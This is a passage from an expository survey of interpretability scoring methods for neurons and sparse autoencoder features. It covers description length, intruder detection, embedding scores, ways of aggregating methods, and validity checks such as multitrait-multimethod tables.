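total length = L(M) + L(D | M)

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, or model, M. L(D | M) is the number needed to state the data D once the receiver knows M. (This L means length, not the language of explanations.) The best explanation has the smallest L(M) + L(D | M).

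Suppose the collection in the example has 1,000 images, each concept costs 10 bits (enough to pick one of about 1,000 concepts) and each connective costs 2. The data are the answers to "does this image activate the unit?" for every image. Leaving aside a few bits for stating how often the unit fires in each group, the totals are:

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the remaining data | Total |
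|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 469 | 469 |
| "Dog" | 10 | 302 | 312 |
| "Dog or cat" | 22 | 195 | 217 |
| List of the 100 images | 469 | 0 | 469 |

"Dog or cat" is clearly the better explanation, because the list is as long as the data it replaces. This preference for short explanations is the theory's main advantage here. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) explains that requiring simplicity prevents a model from memorising accidental patterns.

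However, the 10 bits per concept were a choice. With one word covering both dogs and cats, the winning explanation would take 10 bits instead of 22. *Beyond linear regression* (2022), a paper on models in cognitive neuroscience, identifies this as the main limitation of such measures: someone must first specify the class of models and a scheme for encoding them, and the scheme acts as a prior, a judgement about which models are more likely.

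One could try to avoid favouring any vocabulary by allowing every possible computer program. The Kolmogorov complexity of the data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, since a program can include an interpreter for another language. But the constant may be much larger than the few dozen bits that separate one explanation from another. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) points out the more basic problem that no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The usual remedy is to use a less powerful language, but then one must again choose L.

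Which explanation gives the shortest total description also depends on the amount of data. A third concept that takes 12 bits to state and saves 5 bits on 1,000 images makes the total longer, but on 10,000 similar images it would save 50 bits and make the total shorter. With enough data, the network's own calculation gives the shortest total in any language that allows it, because its length stays the same while correcting the errors of any simpler explanation takes more and more bits. The shortest total description can therefore be far too long for a person to read.

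Prequential coding, another version of the theory, doesn't require stating the model. It adds up the bits needed to encode each item when a learner predicts it from the earlier ones, updating its model as it goes. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* notes that this total depends on the learning algorithm. The score therefore depends on a procedure again, which taking the maximum was meant to prevent.

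One can also fix the quality of the explanation and measure its length. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) does this for a whole SAE by looking for the shortest description that keeps the error below a chosen level. For a single unit, one would measure how long an explanation must be to reach an IoU of, say, 0.6. The dog and cat unit needs two concepts. This length is easy to understand, but it depends on the chosen level as well as on L.

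Description length can rule out lists and replace λ with a choice of code, but it can't determine what the description should be about. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes short descriptions of a network's activations, its parameters and its computations, and calls the length of the parameter description only a proxy for the length of the computation. A similar question arises for units, which can be described by their inputs or by their effects. Paulo and colleagues' reputation feature was easier to describe by its effects.

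### Human experts against the pipeline

When explanations are written in ordinary prose, researchers can only look for signs that they are near the maximum score. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme, compared three sources of explanations for 27 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The first was Delphi, EleutherAI's standard software for explaining and scoring features. The second was an agent, that is, a language model with tools to test hypotheses, alter a feature's activation and rescore its own explanations. The third was a group of interpretability researchers, who could test their own prompts and alter activations.

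The experts did worst. The headline figures are 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but they aren't comparable: 58% is a detection score, while the other two are averages of three scores. The full results are:

| Source | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
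| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

(The embedding score compares numerical encodings of text.) The experts were far behind on detection and fuzzing and nearly level on the third score.

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider this weak evidence of a ceiling, because if neither an agent with more tools nor human experts can beat Delphi, the features themselves may be limiting the scores. The agent's and Delphi's scores also had a correlation of 0.81 across features.

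The experts' results give little support to this idea, because the experts weren't trying to get the highest score. They wrote explanations that covered edge cases, set precise boundaries and described effects on the model's output. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. The maximum for that feature is therefore at least 97.5%, and the experts' lower score doesn't change that bound.

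The agreement between Delphi and the agent is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote all the automated explanations and did all the evaluating. The agent drifted towards Delphi's style because the evaluator rewarded that style, and training an explainer to raise its score would push it towards whatever the evaluator rewards in the same way. Some of the fuzzing score may not come from the explanations. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that the placement of marks in Delphi's test items can reveal the answers.

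Other results from the same project show that Delphi hadn't reached the maximum score. Choosing the best of the three explanations for each feature gives an average of about 85.5%, compared with Delphi's 83.8%. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation also beat both Delphi and the agent. Paulo and colleagues had already found that showing the explainer more examples raises scores slightly. But some of the gain from picking the best explanation may be luck, because each score comes from a limited set of test passages, and the highest of many such scores tends to overstate the true one. In one run, the agent rephrased an explanation 45 times to try to improve its score by 2%.

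The best evidence that features differ comes from Parkhamchuk and Payne, who sorted them by how much of their activation came from a single token. The best score averaged 91.6% for the most concentrated features and 76.7% for the most diffuse, with only five features in each group. The diffuse features could lack a good short explanation, or they could have good explanations that the evaluator applies poorly, as it seems to have done with the experts' qualifications. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller evaluators give lower scores, so a stronger evaluator might close some of the gap.

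La Rosa and Gilpin could prove that they had found the highest possible score because they had ruled out every other formula in their language. Nobody has done this for English sentences. Even a proven maximum applies only to the chosen language. An IoU of 0.04 may mean that a unit has no good explanation, or that its explanation needs a fourth concept or a label the language lacks, such as "vertical rails".

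## The view that a unit can be scored without an explanation

A person might recognise what activates a unit even if no short phrase captures it, just as someone can recognise a friend's handwriting without being able to describe it. A score based on written explanations would miss this. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) propose scoring units without writing explanations. Both had worked on EleutherAI's detection and fuzzing tests, so they are partly criticising their own earlier methods.

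Paulo and Belrose's practical objection is that producing a written explanation requires many choices. Researchers must decide how many examples to show the explainer and of what kind, how to mark the active tokens, whether the explainer should reason before it answers, and how long its explanation should be. Any of these choices can change the score, so it is hard to tell a bad explanation from an uninterpretable feature. Paulo and Belrose also question the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits into a few words.

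Paulo and Belrose call a feature interpretable if a person can tell the passages that activate it from those that don't, without producing an explanation. Their preprint, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), required the person to understand the feature's meaning intuitively and "thereby" tell the passages apart. The preprint's wording treats success at the task as a sign of understanding, whereas the later wording requires only success. This is easier to measure, but a feature would also count as interpretable if the person succeeded by noticing an irrelevant clue.

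### Intruder detection

The idea comes from research on topic models, programs that group the words in a collection of texts into themes. In 2009, Jonathan Chang and colleagues added an out-of-place word to a list of words from one theme and asked people to find it. Paulo and Belrose use whole passages, because many features activate on several tokens in a passage. They build each question as follows:

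1. They sort the feature's activating passages by strength, divide them into ten bands and choose one band.
2. They draw four passages from that band, each 32 tokens long, and highlight the tokens that activate the feature.
3. They add an intruder, a passage that activates some other feature but not this one. They highlight random tokens in it, as many as the activating passages have on average, rounded down.
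4. They show the evaluator the five passages as a numbered list and ask for the number of the intruder.

In the paper's example, a feature responds to units of measurement. Its passages include "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat", and another passage is about a dog walking. The evaluator only has to pick out the dog passage, without producing the phrase "units of measurement". The feature's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the ten bands. Guessing would score 20%.

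Paulo and Belrose tried this on four SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, trained on different layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They answered the questions themselves for 105 features, usually 10 to 20 questions per feature. They mixed the features so the same one rarely came up several times in a row, and they couldn't see which band the passages came from. Their accuracy averaged 64% overall and 78% for the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on only one in seven. The preprint, which covered 56 features, reported nearly the same averages, 65% and 78%.

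The scores of individual features are much less certain than these averages. Someone who guesses on ten questions will get at least three right about a third of the time, so some of the features above 30% may be no easier to recognise than those below it.

Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model, answered 50 questions about each feature. The rank correlation between its scores and the human ones was 0.83 (0.85 in the preprint), where 1 would mean the same order. The model mostly scored features lower than the people did. Paulo and Belrose welcome this, because it suggests that the model wasn't finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. In a smaller comparison on 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. That comparison used only three to five questions per feature, so the gap between 0.86 and 0.69 may be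 chance.

These people were the researchers who designed the test. Readers who know less about language models might recognise fewer features, or different ones. The test also covers only the inputs that activate a feature. The preprint called a feature with a score of 20% or less "clearly uninterpretable", but the later version calls it "probably uninterpretable just by looking at activating contexts". The caution makes sense because some features, like the reputation feature, are easier to recognise by their effects.

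### Example embedding scoring

Intruder detection still needs a capable language model to answer the questions. For a cheaper test, Paulo and Belrose use an embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector, as DreamSim does with pictures. They take one passage that activates the feature, q⁺, and one that doesn't, q⁻, and compare both with a set of activating passages, E⁺, and a set of non-activating ones, E⁻. If s(q, E) is again the average cosine similarity between a query and a set, the two differences are:

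Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺)

Each difference measures how much closer a query is to its own group than to the other group. The differences are the same as in the MIS, except that Δ₋ has the opposite sign. With the similarities from the earlier image example, Δ₊ is again 0.34, while Δ₋ is 0.39 − 0.31 = 0.08 instead of −0.08.

Paulo and Belrose use these differences to calculate an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating query ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They don't specify the calculation, but the natural way is to rank every query by how much closer it is to E⁺ than to E⁻, which gives 0.34 for q⁺ and −0.08 for q⁻. Only the order of these values matters, so the score doesn't require a constant like the α in the MIS.

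In the preprint, the embedding scores correlated at only 0.48 with the human intruder scores, perhaps because the embedding model didn't process the highlighting properly. For the later version, Paulo and Belrose further trained a larger embedding model on similar tasks, and the correlation rose to 0.78, compared with 0.42 for the same model without the extra training. A language model doing intruder detection reached 0.75 in the same comparison, although Paulo and Belrose still describe embedding scores as the weaker of the two in their conclusion.

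The extra training still depended on written explanations, however. Paulo and Belrose took about 300 training features from another language model and kept only those that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The embedding model therefore learned what counts as similar from features that already had good written explanations. It could do worse on features that people recognise but can't describe, which are the ones a score without explanations ought to catch.

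### Examples are explanations too

An evaluator that saw only one passage could not tell whether it activates the feature. The other passages supply that information, as a sentence does in detection. Zimmermann and colleagues call dataset examples a "visual explanation method". Paulo and Belrose nearly agree when they describe embedding scoring as an average over "different sets of explanations and queries", since those explanations are passages. ICLR, which accepted their paper, lists it on its website as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*, a more accurate title.

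The score's definition therefore still includes the method m, which is now the display of highlighted passages from one band of activation strength. The score also doesn't seem to rank units in the same order as every other method, because the human intruder scores agree much less closely with detection than with fuzzing.

The MIS also uses examples rather than sentences, yet Zimmermann and colleagues say that it depends on the explanation method, while Paulo and Belrose present their scores as a more direct measure of interpretability. Paulo and Belrose credit a discussion with David Klindt, one of the MIS paper's three authors, with starting their work. The difference may come from the kinds of examples each group tried. Zimmermann and colleagues could put feature visualisations into the same formula and see the scores fall. Paulo and Belrose tried only real passages. They could also have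 shown artificial text designed to activate each feature, and their scores might have fallen too.

Real examples have a clear advantage over a sentence describing a unit because they are passages that do activate it, while the description can be false. A set of such passages can still mislead, but only because of how they were selected.

The evaluator also has to work out what the examples share, a task that earlier methods gave to the explainer. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) used intruder detection on features from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. The prompt told the evaluator to note what the highlighted parts had in common, starting with the simplest explanation, and then to name the intruder. The evaluator was in effect writing an explanation, though nobody scored it separately.

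A low score can therefore result from a weak evaluator. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, the small model Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 27%, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.52, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 for four stronger models. Anyone who used only the small model would conclude that most of the features were close to uninterpretable. The score depends on the evaluator's ability, just as Paulo and Belrose found that scores based on written explanations depend on the explainer's.

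### The choices that remain

The choice of intruders determines how much the evaluator has to notice. For the feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a randomly chosen intruder will hardly ever contain "stop", so an evaluator can get every question right without noticing the words before it. If the intruders were passages such as "the bus stop", the same evaluator would do much worse on the same feature.

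Jedryszek and Crook found this effect in proteins, which are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid. Their evaluator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the intruder in 34.3% of 5,640 questions. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted found it in 36.3%. The evaluator was right on only 15.3% of the 150 questions in which the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the other four passages, which is no better than guessing. It was right on 34.6% of the other questions about the same features. They probably made this worse by prompting the evaluator to begin with the type of amino acid. They recommend matching intruders on amino acid when researchers want to know whether a feature depends on context.

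Highlighting can also reveal the answer. Jedryszek and Crook centred each passage on the point of strongest activation. When the intruder's highlights were placed at random, a rule that picked the passage with no highlight at its centre was right 80.4% of the time. They fixed this by giving the intruder the highlight pattern of another of the feature's own passages. A rule that saw only the positions of the highlights then scored 20.4%.

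Paulo and Belrose also highlight random tokens in the intruder. The 80.4% applies to their data only if their passages are centred in the same way. But they mention that features sometimes activate on several adjacent tokens, and random highlights would usually be more scattered, so there may be a smaller clue of this kind. They don't report how accurate a rule that uses only the highlights would be. Chen's tests of such rules did not cover intruder detection.

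A feature's score also depends on which activation strengths are tested. Accuracy can be up to 20 points higher in the strongest band than in the weakest. The most interpretable features stay above 75% even when they activate weakly, while accuracy for others drops more sharply. An average over all ten bands could therefore rank two features differently from a score based on the strongest band alone.

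In another experiment, Paulo and Belrose used five passages that all activated the same feature, four from one activation band and one from another. Llama 3.1 70B identified the odd one out 51% of the time when it came from the weakest band and the other four came from the strongest. With one strong passage among four weak ones, its accuracy fell to around 13%, worse than guessing. They conclude that most features can't both be simply on or off and have only one meaning, because passages from different bands would then look alike.

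Even the length allowed for an answer can affect the score. Jedryszek and Crook tested 20 features that each respond to one amino acid, so the right answers should have been easy to find. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17% when its answers were limited to 16 tokens and 97% when the limit was 512. They attribute the low score to the short limit combined with a program that couldn't read the cut-off answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86% under the 16-token limit because it tended to reply with just the number.

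### Whether fewer choices make a better score

A defender can accept all of this and still prefer intruder detection, much as Regnault chose air thermometers over mercury ones. It does not use an explainer, an explainer prompt or an explanation format, so two laboratories have fewer settings to match before they can compare results. Paulo and Belrose claim only that it allows a "more direct and potentially standardized assessment".

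Intruder detection also has an advantage in how it samples examples. Each question can use a new set of passages, so a score based on 50 questions averages over many sets, while a written explanation usually comes from just one. This could matter a great deal, because van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that drawing new examples changed features' scores more than switching the explainer did, for three of the four explanation-based scores they tested. The reply is reasonable, but it still needs evidence, because they did not test intruder detection, and Paulo and Belrose don't report how much their scores change when they repeat the whole procedure.

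Other researchers have removed more of the choices. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces the MonoSemanticity score for units in image models. The score is the average similarity between all pairs of images in a large collection, with more weight given to images that activate the unit strongly. Its definition has no m because no examples are selected for an evaluator, but the similarities still depend on the choice of image encoder.

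*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) also removes the outside encoder. Its Tversky Monosemanticity Score treats each feature as on or off and measures how coherent the feature's set of activations is, without using concept labels.

| Score | Written explanation | Examples in place of one | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
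| Detection | Yes | No | Language model |
| Intruder detection | No | Yes | Person or language model |
| Example embedding scoring | No | Yes | Embedding model |
| MonoSemanticity score | No | No | Image encoder |
| Tversky Monosemanticity Score | No | No | None |

The last two scores are independent of the explanation method by definition, but it is less clear that they measure interpretability. Paulo and Belrose regard human judgement as the gold standard and accept a model as evaluator only if its scores correlate strongly with people's. A formula with no evaluator needs the same check. Filus and Pokuciński report that their score agrees with established indicators of monosemanticity, the property of responding to a single concept. This is useful evidence, but a feature could respond to a single concept that people don't recognise.

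## The view that combining methods gives a general score

Researchers can also keep the explanations and combine the scores from several methods, as Zimmermann and colleagues propose for the MIS. The ranking of units can then depend on the rule used to combine the scores.

Units A and B below come from the earlier example of the two-choice task. Unit C is a new one, and so is the third method, a sentence about each unit. Equally skilled people answer the same queries throughout, so only m changes. The scores are invented:

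| | Exemplars | Feature visualisations | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Unit B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Unit C | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Each unit comes first under one method: A with exemplars, C with feature visualisations and B with sentences.

### What each rule measures

The mean of a unit's scores across the three methods is its expected score if someone picks one of the methods at random. The mean is useful to a reader who can't choose which kind of explanation they will get.

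The workshop version by Zimmermann and colleagues takes the maximum score across methods, which shows how well the most successful method works. This rule suits a researcher who can try every method on a unit and keep the best one. It resembles I*, except that it uses a short list of methods instead of a whole language.

A high minimum means that every method on the list works for that unit. This suits someone who wants a unit to be understandable in any format. However, if a fourth method were so poor that people could only guess, every unit's minimum would fall to about 0.50, and the minimum would no longer distinguish between units.

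Rank voting ignores the sizes of the scores and uses only their order. In the best-known version, the Borda count, each method gives two points to its first unit, one to its second and none to its last. The four rules give these results:

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 | B, A, C |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 | A, C, B |
| Minimum | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.60 | B, C, A |
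| Borda points | 2 | 4 | 3 | B, C, A |

B is the most interpretable unit by three of the rules and the least interpretable by the maximum.

Another problem with rank voting is that a unit's result depends on which other units are in the study. Suppose we add three units that score between 0.80 and 0.90 with exemplars and below 0.55 with the other two methods. They rank between A and B with exemplars and below A, B and C with the other two methods. A now gets 11 points, B 10 and C 9, so A moves from last place to first, although none of the original nine scores has changed.

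A more ambitious approach treats the scores as imperfect readings of something that nobody observes directly. Statisticians call this a latent variable. For example, they may infer a student's general mathematical ability from marks in several exams. In the simplest version, the score of unit u under method m is

s(u, m) = b_m + λ_m · θ_u + error

Here θ_u is the unit's position on the latent variable and b_m is the method's baseline. The loading λ_m measures how closely the method's scores follow θ. The aggregate score is the estimate of θ_u, and methods with higher loadings usually get more weight in it.

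Researchers can estimate the loadings from the correlations between methods. If all scores and θ have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two methods equals the product of their loadings. Suppose that, across many units, exemplar scores correlate at 0.63 with visualisation scores and at 0.54 with sentence scores, and visualisation scores correlate at 0.42 with sentence scores. The loading for exemplars is then √(0.63 × 0.54 / 0.42) = 0.9, and the same calculation gives 0.7 for visualisations and 0.6 for sentences.

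Combining the scores only makes sense if they all reflect one underlying variable. In the three-unit table, exemplar scores correlate negatively with both visualisation scores (−0.97) and sentence scores (−0.40). Three units are far too few to estimate a correlation, but if the same pattern held across thousands, a high exemplar score would count against a unit, and the combined score would be hard to call interpretability.

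### The list, the weights and the scales

All these rules require someone to list the methods and decide which ones count as separate. Sentences written by two different language models could count as one method or two, and so could a set of nine exemplars and a set of ten.

Suppose someone adds an exact copy of the exemplar method to the list. A's mean rises from 0.68 to 0.75, and B's rises only to 0.74, so A now ranks first by mean, even though the copy adds no information about either unit. The copy also moves A past C in the Borda count, though B stays first. The maximum and minimum do not change.

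Near-copies of a method can also distort the estimate of the latent variable θ. If two near-copies correlate at 0.98 with each other and each correlates at 0.30 with a third method, the near-copies each have a loading of 0.99 and the third method has a loading of 0.30. The estimate of θ then reflects almost only what the near-copies have in common.

One remedy is to give two near-identical methods half weight each, but then someone must decide how similar methods have to be to count as near-identical. A more principled choice is to weight each method by how often people use it. If half of all readers see exemplars and a quarter see each of the others, the weighted means are again 0.75 for A and 0.74 for B. Counting exemplars twice is correct here because the mean then predicts how well those readers will do. But the mean would change if readers began using the methods in different proportions,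 even if the units stayed the same.

Adding a near-copy of a method can raise a unit's highest score if the two methods' measurement errors are independent, although adding an exact copy can't. Suppose a unit would score 0.70 under every method if the tests were long enough, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of three scores will average about 0.74, and the highest of ten about 0.78. Researchers can therefore compare two units by their highest scores only if they tried the same number of methods on both.

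Scores from different methods also need a common scale. In the example, exemplar scores range from 0.60 to 0.95 and sentence scores only from 0.55 to 0.70, so exemplars have more influence on which unit has the highest mean. A researcher might standardise the scores by subtracting each method's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The means are then 0.56 for B, −0.17 for C and −0.39 for A, which puts C ahead of A. Standardising isn't clearly better, though, because if the units hardly differ on the sentence test, it mostly magnifies the errors in those scores.

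The scale of the MIS depends on the constant α. Zimmermann and colleagues chose α by matching the range of human scores on a random 5% of the units that people had tested, and they warn that other explanation methods may need different settings. If α divides the similarity difference, as their reported scores suggest, a difference of 0.3 gives a score of 0.87 with α = 0.16 and 0.72 with α = 0.32. Fitting α to human scores separately for each method would give every method's score the same meaning, an estimate of how often people choose correctly. But that requires human data for each method, and DreamSim can't score sentences because it only compares pictures with each other.

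An aggregate score depends on a list of methods, a set of weights and a rule for combining them, instead of on a single method. It could still be general in practice if every sensible list and rule ranked the neurons or features in nearly the same order.

### How much of a score belongs to the unit

A standard statistical model separates the part of a score that belongs to the unit from the rest:

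s(u, m) = μ + a_u + b_m + c_um + e

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The unit term a_u is how far unit u's scores tend to be above or below that average, whatever the method. The method term b_m is how far method m's scores tend to be above or below it across all units. The unit-by-method term c_um accounts for method m suiting unit u unusually well or badly, and e is random error.

In the three-unit table, μ is 0.69. A's scores average 0.01 below it, and exemplar scores average 0.07 above it, so the first three terms predict that A will score about 0.76 with exemplars. Its actual score is 0.95. The remaining 0.19 comes from c_um and e, and separating them requires repeating the test.

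When this is done for all nine scores, differences between units account for only 5% of the variation (measured by squared deviations from μ). Differences between methods account for 24%, and unit-by-method effects and error account for the other 71%. Even the 5% may be due to chance, because averages of three scattered scores will differ somewhat anyway. The rules disagree so much because the units in the table hardly differ in general interpretability.

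Suppose instead that B scores 0.10 below A under every method and C scores 0.20 below A. Every method ranks the units A, B, C, and so do the mean, the maximum, the minimum and the Borda count. When the unit term is large compared with c_um and e, the choice of rule hardly affects the order.

The model also shows how many methods a general score would need. If every unit gets the same k methods, the method terms raise or lower all the means equally and don't affect the comparison. The share of the variance in the units' means that comes from the unit term is

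σ²_a / (σ²_a + (σ²_c + σ²_e) / k)

where σ²_a, σ²_c and σ²_e are the variances of the unit term, the unit-by-method term and the error. If σ²_a is 0.8 and the other two add up to 0.2, the share is already 80% with one method and 92% with three. If σ²_a is 0.2 and the other two add up to 0.8, it is 20% with one method, 43% with three and 71% with ten. Reaching 90% would take 36 methods. They would also have to be 36 different methods, since the formula assumes that their unit-by-method effects are unrelated, and near-copies share them.

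Repeating each test with new material reduces σ²_e but not σ²_c. A method can therefore pass Regnault's comparability test and still disagree with the others, because the repeatable part of its score consists of both a_u and c_um. The sizes of these terms have to be measured, as in van der Ben and colleagues' comparison of new examples with new explainers.

### Campbell and Fiske's table

Two methods may agree because they share a flaw. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking for this with a multitrait-multimethod table. The researcher measures at least two traits, which can be anything the researcher wants to measure, using several methods for each. The table lists the correlations between these measures, and its diagonal shows how consistent each measure is with itself.

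Measures of the same trait should correlate well even if they use different techniques, which is called convergent validity. Measures of different traits should correlate much less, which is called divergent validity. If measures agree mainly when they use the same technique, the technique is probably producing some of the agreement.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, applied the table to 200 units from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Half were neurons and half were SAE features. One trait was faithfulness, or how much a unit affects the model's output. To measure it, they nudged the model's internal state in the unit's direction or removed the unit's contribution, then measured the change in output in several ways. The other trait was readability, or how easily people can understand a unit. They measured it mainly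 by how similar in meaning the unit's top tokens were, separately for tokens that activate the unit (the input side) and tokens that it makes the model produce (the output side).

They first dropped four measures whose consistency fell below 0.9, a conventional minimum in test theory. One was the simulation score from Bills and colleagues, which changed too much between two runs on the same units. They compared the remaining measures with Kendall's τ, which is the share of unit pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

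| Measures compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two measures of faithfulness | About 0.5 on average | About 75% |
| Faithfulness and readability | 0.0 to 0.3 | 50 to 65% |
| Input and output readability | Below 0.15 | Below 58% |

(The last column follows from τ if there are no ties.)

The faithfulness measures pass the test only moderately well. Two of them still disagree on about a quarter of the pairs. They agree more when they use the same method to alter the model or to measure the change in its output, so part of the agreement seems to come from the shared technique.

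The result for readability matters more for a general score, because input and output readability are almost unrelated. The simulation score shows the same split, with a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.67 for input readability and 0.12 for output readability. Averaging the two kinds of readability would give a middling score both to a unit with clear inputs and obscure effects and to one with obscure inputs and clear effects, such as Paulo and colleagues' reputation feature.

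Li and colleagues compared ways of scoring a unit, so their table mostly varies the evaluator, j, and the data. A test of the MIS proposal would use exemplars, feature visualisations and sentences as the methods, and would also need a second trait, such as how often each unit activates. If exemplar scores correlated no better with sentence scores than with activation frequency, there would be little reason to think that the exemplar and sentence scores measured a shared property called interpretability.

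### Pooling raters and counting votes

Researchers already combine judgements in two related settings, and both show what is missing when the judgements come from explanation methods.

The first is crowdsourcing, which *Beyond Top Activations* used to score explanations from five methods for 100 neurons in each of two image networks. Paid raters saw an explanation, such as "lizard", with 15 images and marked those that contained the concept. Three raters judged each of 180 images for every pair of neuron and explanation, at about $2.20 per pair. The explanation's score was the correlation between the pooled answers and the neuron's activations.

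In an earlier version of the study, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, described three ways to pool the answers for an image. One can average them, take a majority vote, or use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present. Bayes' rule needs an error rate, which they measured at 13%, and a prior, which is the probability before anyone has looked. Suppose two of three raters say yes and the prior is 5%. The average is 0.67 and the majority vote is 1, but Bayes' rule gives

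(0.87² × 0.13 × 0.05) / (0.87² × 0.13 × 0.05 + 0.13² × 0.87 × 0.95) ≈ 0.26

The probability is low because the concept is rare, so it is more likely that two raters wrongly said yes than that one wrongly said no. With three yes answers, the probability rises to 0.94.

The pooling rule changed the scores considerably. For the second network, the best method, Linear Explanations, averaged 0.12 with a majority vote and 0.25 with Bayes' rule when the prior came from SigLIP, a model that judges how well a text fits an image. This version of Linear Explanations also learned its explanations from SigLIP, so that prior may favour it. *Beyond Top Activations* describes the order of the methods as "quite consistent". Linear Explanations came first every time, but another method, MAIA, was last of five with the majority vote and third with the SigLIP prior.

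Pooling raters makes sense because the image either contains a lizard or doesn't. The calculation assumes that there is one true answer and that raters' errors are random, which is only roughly right even here. The raters' agreement was 0.19 and 0.27 on the two networks, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 on a smaller and clearer set. Some of the disagreement came from ambiguous images and from explanations that no rater could apply, such as "Undetermined Selectivity". But when exemplars give unit A 0.95 and sentences give it 0.55, there may be no single true score that both methods are estimating. In the model's terms, pooling raters reduces e, while pooling methods averages over c_um.

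The second setting is voting. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared six methods that rank a layer's 768 neurons by how strongly each is linked to a given concept, such as a part of speech. Nobody knows the correct ranking, so they assumed that neurons found by several methods are more likely to be correct. They scored each method by the average overlap between its top neurons and those of the other methods. They also combined all the rankings with a Borda-style count and measured each method's overlap with the result.

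The Probeless method came first on both measures for the language model BERT, scoring 0.27 and 0.53, compared with 0.02 on each for random neurons. A method based on Gaussian distributions scored 0.09 and 0.17. These scores rate the methods, since the purpose of the vote is to find out which method to trust. The vote also gives neurons points, but these show how strongly a neuron is linked to one concept rather than how interpretable it is.

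Fan and colleagues acknowledge that methods with nearly identical rankings could form a "lobby" and skew the consensus, just as the copied exemplar method lifted unit A. Two of their six methods train a linear classifier with a penalty that favours a small number of neurons, and these two shared up to 64% of their top neurons. A new method that found different but equally important neurons would also score badly. Fan and colleagues hope to avoid both problems by including many methods based on different theories, and they compare the methods in pairs so that a lobby would be visible. A general interpretability score built by vote would need the same precautions.

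### Keeping the scores separate

The alternative to an aggregate is a profile, several scores reported side by side. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, take this approach to verbal descriptions of units in language models. They argue that people often write descriptions to do well on one measure, and that such descriptions may do badly on others. Their profile has four scores:

- Clarity tests whether the description is precise enough to produce text that activates the unit. A language model writes passages from the description, and the score compares the unit's activations on them with those on random passages. It equals |2 · AUROC − 1|, so it is 0 when the two groups are indistinguishable and 1 when they separate perfectly.
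- Responsiveness uses the same formula on real passages. A language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept, and the researchers discard those that express it only partly.
- Purity measures whether strong activations occur only with the concept. Going through the rated passages from the strongest activation to the weakest, one notes the share of concept passages so far each time another one appears, and averages these shares.
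- Faithfulness tests whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write about the concept. If 5% of the outputs mention the concept with the unit switched off and 24% do at the most effective setting, the score is (0.24 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.20.

Responsiveness and purity are calculated from the same passages but can differ widely. Suppose 10 of 100 passages contain the concept. Ten unrelated passages activate the unit most strongly, the ten concept passages come next, and the other 80 come last. Responsiveness is 0.78, because the concept passages activate the unit more strongly than 80 of the 90 others. Purity is only 0.33, because the ten strongest activations come from unrelated passages.

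Differences like this can help researchers find out what is wrong. Puri and colleagues give four examples:

| Unit and description | Pattern of scores | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The unit responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", and the description is "belt" | Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The description is close but not specific enough |
| The unit responds to "each" and to many unrelated words | Lower clarity and purity | The unit also responds to other things |
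| The description gives the unit's main concept correctly | Low purity | The unit has several meanings |
| The description is too general | Low responsiveness and purity | The description needs narrowing |

A better description would help in the first and last cases. In the other two, much of the problem is in the unit. The average score could be equally low in all four cases, so a reader could not tell from it which kind of problem it was.

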